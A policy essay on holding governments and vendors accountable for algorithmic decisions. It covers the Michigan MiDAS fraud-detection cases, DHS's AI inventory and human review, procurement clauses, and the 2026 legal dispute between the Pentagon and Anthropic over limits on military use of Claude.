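| FAST, a software company | Configured almost all of the system and trained staff | The agency wrote the rules and FAST followed them | Judge let the claim continue |
| CSG, a consultancy | Helped write the specification and managed the project | It gave advice and had no power over policy | Judge let the claim continue |
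| Sharon Moffet-Massey, agency director from April 2014 | Had the final say on forms and changes | MiDAS was almost complete when she arrived, and she knew of no "issues" | Immunity on appeal |
| Stephen Geskey, head of policy | Helped develop or approve some forms | He had advised against the logic trees for fraud | Immunity on appeal |
| Shemin Blundell, head of collections | Ran the team that recovered the money | Her work came after the fraud finding | Claim dismissed |
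| Debra Singleton, collections manager | Dealt with people who owed money | She had no power to stop collection | Claim dismissed |

Most of these explanations are partly true, but several fail Thompson's test. CSG recommended that a human examiner review each finding, but it also suggested income spreading and helped write a bid specification that required the system to decide cases "without staff intervention". FAST had promised in its contract that the notices would meet legal requirements for delivery. Geskey has a better excuse, since his superiors ignored his advice, but he later drafted the agency's letter to the US Department of Labor defending automated decisions. Singleton has the strongest excuse, because she could not have known from her own work which debts were false and could have done little about them.

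### What the courts held

The US Constitution mainly restricts government, so a person who sues a company for violating constitutional rights must first show that the company was a "state actor", meaning that the law can treat its conduct as the state's. In 2018 the district court held that the plaintiffs had alleged enough to treat CSG and SAS, which supplied fraud-detection software, as state actors. FAST did not dispute the point at that stage.

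FAST later argued that it had followed the agency's directions in good faith. The judge rejected this defence because it protects people who rely on the law as it stands, and Michigan law at the time required the agency's representatives to examine claims. FAST also argued that software is not a "person" anyone can sue. The appeals court had already observed that "MiDAS did not create itself", so this argument also failed.

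These rulings allowed the claims to proceed but did not find either company liable. The judge also refused to let the plaintiffs represent everyone MiDAS had accused, so the case covered only four people instead of tens of thousands. In June 2023 the federal appeals court gave Moffet-Massey and Geskey qualified immunity, which protects officials unless they break clearly established law. According to the opinion, in FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, all four plaintiffs had received notices and a chance to appeal before the state took anything from them, and no earlier case clearly showed that this was inadequate. Ferguson (2023), in *Mich. Staffers Not Liable For Unemployment Fraud Error*, reports that the judges were divided and sharply criticised the system. The claims against two of the companies were still pending almost ten years after MiDAS started.

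The $20 million came from a different case, the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), which three claimants brought against the agency itself. The court held, four to three, that people can seek money from the state when it violates their rights under Michigan's constitution. Justice Megan Cavanagh wrote that the state is then "liable for the harm it causes", as quoted in AP's *State can be sued over fraud accusations* (2022). The Institute for Justice's *Michigan* explains that the right does not apply where another branch of government already offers an adequate remedy.

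### Suing the agency

Due process, the constitutional right to fair procedure before government takes away liberty or property, has been the most successful legal route. It helps plaintiffs because they don't have to prove how the software went wrong; the agency's failure to explain a decision can be enough. The Houston teachers won the right to a trial because they had no meaningful way to check their scores, and the district soon settled and dropped the software. Claimants in Arkansas and Idaho persuaded courts to stop the programs that had cut their care.

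Such a victory usually ends the use of a system without compensating the people it harmed. Damages are even harder to win from federal officials. In *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), the US Supreme Court all but ended damages claims based directly on the Constitution unless Congress has authorised them (Federalist Society, *State Court Docket Watch*, 2022). Someone wrongly singled out by a border agency's software may therefore have a weaker claim than someone wrongly accused by MiDAS, though Congress allows some suits against the federal government over its officers' wrongful acts.

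Due process, the strongest legal route, also offers little help when a system fails to protect someone. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has used software that scores the danger to a child from 1 to 20. If such a tool gave a child in Joshua DeShaney's position a low score, and social workers left him at home, the Supreme Court's decision in DeShaney's case suggests that the child would have no constitutional claim. A swimmer whom a coastguard's camera missed would probably have no such claim either.

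### Suing the vendor

Crawford and Schultz proposed in 2019 that courts treat vendors as state actors when their AI supplies the reasoning behind a government decision. They rely on three tests that courts already use, any of which may be enough:

- **Public function:** the company does work that traditionally only the state has done. A private doctor treating prisoners meets this test.
- **Compulsion:** the state controlled or strongly encouraged the conduct.
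- **Joint participation:** the company and the agency were so entangled that they acted together.

If courts accepted the proposal, a judge could order the company that wrote the code to hand over evidence and correct the fault. The company would also have a reason to look for violations before selling the system. Crawford and Schultz think the case is strongest where the agency can't repair the harm and no other law applies to the vendor.

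A government contract does not by itself make a company a state actor. Employees of the jam maker Smucker's argued that it became one by enforcing a federal vaccine requirement for contractors. An appeals court disagreed, noting that "making jam is simply not a government function" (Bradley's *Smucker's Out of a Jam* (2023) describes the ruling). Scoring a benefit claim is much closer to a government function. But Crawford and Schultz exclude general-purpose software, including general-purpose AI, from their theory, and agencies now buy a lot of general-purpose AI. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had a tool that scored job applicants using OpenAI's GPT-4. Under this theory, a court might treat a firm that adapted the model for hiring as a state actor, but probably not OpenAI. The theory is also weaker where an official keeps real discretion, so a human reviewer can help protect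 the vendor as well as the agency.

Ordinary injury claims face another obstacle when the customer is the federal government. In 1983 a Marine helicopter crashed into the sea off Virginia. Its co-pilot, David Boyle, survived the impact but drowned, and his father blamed an escape hatch that opened outwards against the water. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that a military supplier is not liable under state law for a design defect if:

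- the government approved reasonably precise specifications
- the equipment met them
- the supplier warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not

Lower courts disagree about how far this government contractor defence extends beyond military equipment. It fits trained AI models poorly because much of their behaviour comes from training data rather than from a specification that an official approved. The defence would be stronger if, for example, a border agency had chosen the level of certainty at which a camera sends an alert. An agency that takes more control of a design may therefore protect its vendor better while keeping some immunity of its own. The condition about warnings is still valuable because a vendor that conceals a known fault loses the defence.

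### Asking for the records

Journalists and lawyers can use public records laws to learn about a system before anyone sues, but the federal Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court widened that exemption by dropping a requirement to show that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. Commercial information now counts as confidential if the company normally keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy.

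The agency often has little to disclose. Crawford and Schultz cite a study in which Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman asked local governments for records about their algorithms. Few governments had many records, because either nobody had written them or a contractor had kept them.

### Human review at Homeland Security

The US Department of Homeland Security must publish an inventory of its AI uses. Under a 2025 memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), a use is "high-impact" if its output is "a principal basis" for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety. High-impact tools need testing, an impact assessment, trained staff, monitoring and a way to appeal. OMB presumes that many law enforcement tools are high-impact, but an agency can decide that a particular tool is not.

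DHS listed 238 uses of AI in January 2026, including 134 by Customs and Border Protection and ICE, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* counts 55 high-impact uses and 49 that DHS had presumed to be high-impact but then decided were not. DHS released those 49, or 47 per cent of the 104, from the stricter rules for high-impact uses.

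One of the 49 is ELITE, a Palantir tool that extracts addresses from records such as warrants and helps ICE find people to deport. DHS says, in wording reproduced by DHS AI Explorer, that ELITE supplies only addresses and that officers "review and validate" its output before acting. This defense has some merit, since a phone book isn't high-impact just because police use it, and an officer who checks an address against another record may catch a mistake. But a Just Security analysis points out that "a principal basis" need only be an important factor in a decision. Officers rely heavily on the address they have when deciding where to go, and a family at the wrong one could suffer serious harm.

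Human review depends on the reviewer's information and freedom to disagree. Michigan's staff had neither, and 44 per cent of the findings they took part in were wrong. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches after face recognition software matched his driving licence photo to a blurry image. A detective had put his picture in a photo line-up, and a security contractor who had not seen the theft had picked him out, so two people had reviewed the match without correcting it. The city later paid Williams $300,000 and agreed not to arrest anyone on a face recognition match alone.

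Human reviewers also miss whatever the software leaves out. Froude discusses Anduril's border surveillance towers, which alert agents when they detect a person. DHS says the towers are not high-impact because they only send alerts. An agent can dismiss a false alert, but has no reason to look at footage that triggered no alert, even if it shows someone collapsing in the desert.

DHS could support its claim with data on how often officers reject a tool's wrong flags. Suppose a tool flags 1,000 people and an audit finds that 300 of the flags are wrong. If officers had rejected 280 of those, their review would be working, but if they had rejected only ten, it would be little more than a formality.

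Even some tools that DHS acknowledges are high-impact have gone into use without the required protections. Agents began using Mobile Fortify, which identifies people from their faces and fingerprints, in May 2025. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reports that ICE still had no appeal process or adequate fail-safe for it in January 2026. OMB had told agencies to stop any high-impact use that did not comply by 3 April. DHS did not publish its updated inventory until July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found that DHS had generally filled in the missing sections. DHS had also reclassified one screening tool as high-impact, but it had downgraded a travellers' identity app without giving a reason and deleted the description of that app's safeguards.

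The Government Accountability Office found that DHS's January AI inventory contained the required information, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). Levinson-Waldman and Stafford argue in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (2026) that DHS has failed to meet even the minimal standards the Trump administration set. Both judgments could be right, since an agency can complete every required field without reporting how often its tool is wrong.

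A DHS directive that took effect in September 2026 lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, including its ban on improper mass surveillance. *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) quotes Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who objects that waivers need no independent review or notice to Congress and never expire. Waivers must be consistent with law and government-wide policy, and ICE says its use of AI remains subject to governance and reporting requirements. DHS could put the waiver power to good use by publishing each waiver with its reasons and an end date. One named official would then be answerable for the decision, which the problem of many hands usually prevents.

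### What a contract can fix

Agencies have the most power over a vendor before they sign. These terms would address the failures in Arkansas, Houston and Michigan:

| Gap | Contract term | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The agency can't explain the system | Rights to inspect and test it, for the agency, public auditors and courts | Houston could have checked a teacher's score before a lawsuit |
| Nobody can reconstruct a decision | Logs of the data, software version, output and what the official did | A reviewer could see whether staff ever overruled the software |
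| The agency learns of faults late | Notice of serious incidents within 72 hours, including faults found at other customers | One state's errors could warn the next |
| The agency can't afford to leave | An exit plan, with usable data, a handover and a period of continued service | Officials could switch off a faulty system without stopping payments |
| The vendor bears little of the cost | No liability cap for concealed faults or breaches of legal duties | A vendor would lose money by hiding a known error |

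OMB issued its main rules for federal AI purchases in April 2025. They direct agencies to avoid dependence on one vendor by seeking portable data, knowledge transfer and clear prices, and to keep monitoring a system's performance and risks after buying it. They also bar vendors from using non-public government data to train commercial models without consent. A later memorandum calls for basic documentation from sellers of large language models. These rules help most with monitoring systems and leaving vendors, and much less with compensation. They do not bind state agencies.

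State AI contracts often include little on transparency, fairness or accountability. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) analysed AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah. It classed 77 per cent of the provisions as boilerplate, while 5.3 per cent dealt with transparency and 2.4 per cent with fairness and accountability. These figures do not measure the strength of the clauses, and one good audit clause can do more than ten vague ones. Some of the contracts last a decade or more, and states often adopt terms that another state negotiated, so a bad clause can stay in force for years and spread to other states.

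The researchers recommend standard clauses based on NIST's risk framework, closer review of riskier purchases, and a fact sheet from every vendor before a state awards or renews a contract. Fact sheets would be the easiest to introduce, but an agency also needs inspection rights to check what vendors report.

Vendors have reasonable objections to some of these terms. A rival could copy a published scoring method, and a fraudster could learn to evade it. That justifies confidential inspection, but not keeping the method from the agency that uses it. Unlimited liability would raise prices and could drive out small firms, so a cap is fair for ordinary errors that the vendor reports promptly. Vendors can also fairly refuse to pay for harm caused by a policy the agency insisted on. A log of who requested each rule would protect them, and would have settled much of the argument over MiDAS.

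Purchasing rules can miss systems that an agency does not formally buy. New Orleans paid nothing for the Palantir software its police used to identify likely offenders and victims. Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* reports that British officials describe their work with AI companies as "collaborations" and not "procurement". Safeguards should depend on what a system does to people, regardless of what the agency paid for it.

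A contract also can't protect people from an agency that wants the wrong thing. Michigan wanted automatic findings of fraud, so it would have had little reason to use an audit clause against a system that was doing what the state had asked. People need rights that do not depend on the agency. Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* describes a 2016 French law that requires agencies to tell people when an algorithm made an administrative decision about them, let them appeal to a human, and open the algorithm to public records requests. In Michigan, such an appeal would have helped only if the reviewer had been free to ignore the logic trees.

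Writing for the free-market Reason Foundation, Sill (2026) argues in *Government agencies must be held responsible for negative outcomes* that agencies should answer for their vendors' AI as well as their own. This is the right starting point, because a person denied benefits or stopped at a border should not have to work out which of several companies made the mistake. The agency should compensate the person and then recover what it can from the vendor. Officials who knew their agency would have to pay first would also have a strong reason to negotiate a better contract.

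## What power does a government keep over an AI company it depends on?

A government can regulate an AI company, stop buying from it or take it to court, but each of these steps may disrupt public services if the government's own agencies rely on the company. For example, FedRAMP's reviewers distrusted a Microsoft product, but FedRAMP authorised it largely because agencies were already using it. In March 2026 the US government shut Anthropic out of defence work for refusing to lift two limits on military use. By April, officials were discussing how to use the company's newest model to protect American computer networks.

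### How dependence weakens a supervisor

Only about five companies train frontier models, so an agency that falls out with one has few alternatives, and it has none if it needs an ability that only that company's model has. In *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024), Sitaraman and Pascal warn that a sole supplier can charge more, demand concessions or even withhold a critical product over a political disagreement. They cite Elon Musk, who acknowledged withholding Starlink satellite service to thwart a Ukrainian attack during the war with Russia.

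Changing supplier takes time, even on the president's orders. In late February Trump gave the Pentagon six months to stop using Anthropic's Claude models. On 11 September, Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) described the fast-tracked move as still under way. The Pentagon finished withdrawing Claude more than a month after the deadline, according to Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026). New suppliers also need security clearance. Anthropic's clearance for classified projects took 18 months, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

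When officials buy a service, they stop doing the work themselves. They become worse at judging the supplier, as Cordelli predicts of privatisation in general, and less able to take the work back. They can then become lenient for fear of losing access. CAISI and UK AISI also face this risk because they test only what developers agree to show them.

### A bargain with numbers

A simple bargaining model devised by the mathematician John Nash shows how much a side loses by having a poor alternative to a deal. If an AI service is worth $100 million a year to an agency and costs the company $20 million to supply, a deal creates $80 million of value. In the model, each side gets what it would have if talks failed, plus half of whatever remains of the $80 million.

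If the agency could gain $60 million by buying a rival's service, a deal with the first company would add only $20 million to that. The agency gets half of that $20 million, so it gains $70 million in total and pays the company $30 million. The table shows how the result changes with the alternatives, in millions of dollars a year.

| If talks fail | Agency's alternative | Company's alternative | Price | Agency's gain |
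|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agency buys from a good rival | 60 | 0 | 30 | 70 |
| The agency buys from a weak rival | 30 | 0 | 45 | 55 |
| The agency goes without | 0 | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| The agency's services break down | −60 | 0 | 90 | 10 |
| Services break down, and a government ban costs the company other business | −60 | −100 | 40 | 60 |

The service is the same in every row, but the agency's gain falls from $70 million to $10 million as its alternative gets worse. Instead of using its advantage to charge more, the company could insist that the agency give up its right to inspect the model.

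The last row shows that a government can recover bargaining power by making failed talks expensive for the company. But the agency still depends on the company as much as before, and its services would still break down if talks failed. The model assumes that the company cares only about money. In practice, talks might well fail, because a company that refuses on principle may accept the ban, and then both sides would suffer the losses they had threatened each other with.

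### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which uses its Claude Mythos Preview model for cyber defence. According to Just Security, the model could reportedly find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave it to a handful of organisations that run critical infrastructure and committed $100 million to help them strengthen their systems before criminals had similar tools.

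Anthropic chose those organisations itself. No law set criteria for the choice, so an electricity company left off the list had nobody to appeal to. In Anthropic's favour, it had to act quickly, and it briefed senior US officials before anyone outside the company used the model. It later extended access to government partners.

Later in April, a group of unauthorised users reportedly got past the restriction and gained access to Mythos and other Anthropic models. A government that relied on Anthropic to keep the model away from criminals therefore also relied on the company's security.

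Mythos quickly changed how the White House dealt with Anthropic. In February the president had ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products. By early May his staff were drafting guidance that would let agencies bypass the Pentagon's blacklisting and adopt new Anthropic models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*. News reports in the court record said the National Security Agency and NASA had already started deploying Mythos.

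Axios also reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos. Anthropic's lead over commercially available models had lasted about a month, so the government soon had an alternative. A month is still a long time to depend on one company if attackers may soon have similar capabilities.

Foreign governments had less to bargain with. They still benefited from Glasswing, because fixing a popular browser protects its users everywhere. But software used only by one country's hospitals could go unexamined unless Anthropic or one of its partners chose to examine it. European Union law already required Anthropic to reduce systemic risks, but according to Just Security, officials could not enforce that requirement until August. In June, the US export control order against Anthropic's next models barred all foreign nationals from access, including allied governments.

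### What the Pentagon and Anthropic demanded

Military and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Its terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

That autumn the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably and that AI enabled forms of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. He repeatedly offered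 to help the department move to another supplier.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said that the department had many other vendors and that none of them would ever hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would treat the company as a danger to national security. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions, which would treat the company as essential to national security.

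Anthropic refused on 26 February, and the government responded in three steps:

- On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, allowing six months for agencies such as the Pentagon.
- About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence.
- On 3 March he formally designated the company a supply chain risk, which excluded it from supplying national security systems.

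Talks continued anyway. On 4 March, Under Secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close", just after writing the memorandum justifying the designation.

### Two courts and two statutes

The government relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for the company on most of its claims. The statute in her case covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or maliciously subvert a system. Anthropic showed that it could not access, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

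Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had given the company no hearing beforehand. She also found that no statute let Hegseth forbid contractors from dealing with the company on unrelated matters. But she accepted that the department may choose whichever AI supplier it likes.

On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the government under a broader procurement law from 2018. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

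The majority read the 2018 law as covering anyone who might manipulate a product so that it stops performing, whatever the motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). It reasoned that Anthropic had no remote switch but shapes each new version of Claude through training, and that the department cannot keep using an old version forever. It also found that the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its views. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

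The two rulings can coexist. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, but Lin's ruling rejects the wider government ban. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026) expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

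### A veto or a refusal to sell?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The charge has some force because the company was forbidding lawful uses, which elected officials had not forbidden. Voters also have no way to remove Amodei, whereas they can remove a president who misuses AI. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had proposed in December 2025 that the department call them in real time if it needed an exception. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that the military cannot plan properly if a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

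Anthropic's defenders see it as a supplier declining to sell something it thinks unsafe. The Pentagon had worked with Claude under both restrictions before it objected to them. The restrictions were only written terms, since Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the department used its model. There is no evidence that Anthropic tried to stop the operation its executive had asked about, and Amodei told the department that he had no objection to it. In May the company's lawyer argued that a government dissatisfied with a model can choose not to buy it, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

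A company's refusal to sell becomes a veto when the buyer has no other supplier. Hegseth said the Pentagon had many other vendors, so by his own account Anthropic could not have stopped it from doing much. If Claude had been the only usable model, the company's terms would in practice have limited what the military could do, and Hegseth's charge would have been much stronger. Either way, a contract is a poor way to decide how much a government may surveil its citizens, because the next supplier may not ask for any limit. Congress could set one that applies to every supplier.

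The dispute may also make suppliers less candid. Henderson warned that whoever replaces Anthropic will have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Vincent (2026) reported in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider* that a bipartisan group of 17 former officials told the court its ruling would "threaten all defense contractors". A government needs developers to tell it when a model is too unreliable for a task, and companies will be slower to do so if the Pentagon may treat the warning as disloyalty.

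The government's lawyers also said the Pentagon cannot evaluate the AI models it buys as it would hardware, because they are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque," according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). If that is right, the Pentagon will have the same problem with models from the company that replaces Anthropic.

### Which levers remain

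| Lever | Legal basis | Speed | Main side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop buying | Procurement law and contracts | Immediate on paper; over seven months for the Pentagon | The agency loses a useful tool |
| Exclude a supplier as a risk | Two supply chain statutes | Days | Other suppliers may hide safety concerns |
| Defense Production Act | A 1950 statute that Congress must renew from time to time | Days, unless the company sues | Firms may avoid defence work |
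| Export controls | A 2018 statute, with disputed reach over access to models | Hours | Allies and foreign staff lose access |
| Control of chips | Export law abroad; probably a new statute at home | Fast abroad, slow at home | Harmless projects may wait too |
| Public ownership | An act of Congress, with compensation for any seizure | Years | High cost; key staff may leave |

A government's purchasing power gives it less leverage over an AI company than it appears to. The Pentagon's agreement with Anthropic was worth at most $100 million a year, but the company estimated that the government's measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars by driving away defence contractors and related clients. Most of the pressure therefore came from threats to Anthropic's other business (the last row of the bargaining table), and Lin held the broadest of those threats unlawful. An agency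 can lawfully improve its position by keeping a second supplier ready and negotiating an exit plan before it signs.

The Defense Production Act lets a president require companies to accept defence orders and fill them first. It is much less clear whether the Act lets a president order a company to sell a model on terms it has never offered. The Commerce Department's rules allow a company to reject such an order if the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale or asks for something it doesn't supply. Anthropic could have made both arguments. The government could have answered that it wanted the same Claude it already had, without a clause that hindered national defence. A court might have had to decide whether an order to retrain a model compels speech.

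The Defense Production Act is more useful for visibility into developers. President Biden's 2023 order relied on it to make developers report their largest training runs. Some critics thought this stretched a law meant for wartime production, but a president could issue a similar order without waiting for Congress. A reporting order also wouldn't disrupt a developer's products or customers, so the government could use it even against a company whose services it can't do without.

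Export controls work fast, but they govern who receives a technology, so they do little about a dangerous model that a developer uses only with American staff. Just Security considers chip controls the most promising option, because only a few firms make chips and the machines that produce them. It proposes that governments license the largest training runs and make access to large amounts of computing power depend on a risk assessment. The government could then refuse a new training run without switching off the models that agencies already use. But chip controls do nothing about existing models, and better training methods will slowly weaken the controls.

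Seizing a company would be the fastest way to bring it into public ownership, but a president could not do that alone. In 1952 President Truman took over the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to seize them. Congress could authorise a seizure, but the government would have to compensate the owners, perhaps with hundreds of billions of dollars, and could not compel the researchers to stay.

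### Should a government build its own AI?

Sitaraman and Pascal would rather have the government build its own AI. Under their plan for "public AI", the state would own and run data centres, organise public data, train models and hire the people to do it. It would also regulate private AI firms much as it has regulated railways and power companies. Chip makers and cloud providers would have to serve all customers on equal terms, and rules could stop one company from controlling several layers of the industry.

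Some proponents of a public AI system argue that it would free the government from the whims of individual executives and give officials the knowledge to judge private products. They also argue that companies would offer better terms to a customer that could do the work itself. In their view, existing public projects fall short because these projects depend on private firms for much of their computing power. One of the larger projects, at the Department of Energy, had a budget request of $455 million.

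Lockwood, who has worked in both government supercomputing and the AI industry, replies in *A critique of the call for public AI*. His main objection is that the government would struggle to hire leading AI engineers, who are not "affordable" by its standards and also want a clear mission and a workplace that supports high performers. He thinks that Sitaraman and Pascal overlook decades of successful partnership, in which contractors run national laboratories such as Oak Ridge and companies build their supercomputers. He also disputes that AI firms face little competition, since they compete with one another for customers and talent. He adds that strict regulation might drive the industry abroad.

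Lockwood also asked when a major technology firm had ever withheld a critical product over a political difference. The Anthropic dispute is the closest case so far, and it partly supports both sides. The company refused terms that the government considered essential. But it kept supplying Claude and offered to help with the move, and the government ended the relationship.

His point about staff is persuasive against trying to overtake the leading developers, but a public system could be useful without doing that. In the bargaining table, an agency whose services would break down without a deal gains $10 million from one, while an agency that can go without a deal gains $40 million. A plain public model that kept essential services running would therefore be worth $30 million a year to the first agency, even if the agency never used it. The national laboratories that Lockwood praises would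 be a sensible place to run such a model, since the government owns them and contractors hire the staff.

Public AI also has a political drawback. A government laboratory could not have refused Hegseth's demand to allow all lawful uses. Sitaraman and Pascal expect Congress, the courts and the press to watch a public system more closely than a private one. Lockwood doubts that anything the government builds would be free of powerful people's interests. As a government needs outside companies less, its citizens depend more on Congress, the courts and the press to check its use of AI.

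### Countries with no frontier developer

Most governments can neither seize a frontier developer nor invoke an American statute against it. They risk losing access because of a decision by the company or by Washington, as the June export order showed. What they can do depends on what else they have:

- **A large market.** The European Commission can restrict or recall a model, and a developer that wants European customers has a reason to comply. But a recall would also take the model away from European hospitals and businesses.
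- **A place in the supply chain.** The Dutch company ASML makes machines that chip factories need, TSMC of Taiwan makes the most advanced chips, and Samsung of South Korea makes chips too. Their governments could trade cooperation on export controls for guaranteed access to models. The threat to stop supplies would be costly to carry out, because those companies need American customers.
- **Expertise.** Britain's testers get early access to models partly because developers find their work useful. Smaller countries could pool their money and staff to offer the same.

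A government with none of these can still improve its fallback option by downloading an open-weight model. Just Security treats such models as a danger because nobody can withdraw one after its developer publishes the weights. For a dependent country this is also an advantage, since no foreign company or president can switch the model off. The country would have to maintain and secure the model itself, which CAISI's tests of DeepSeek suggest could be hard. Even so, a small state could use a foreign company's better model day to day and keep a downloaded one ready for services that cannot stop, such as emergency calls and benefit payments.
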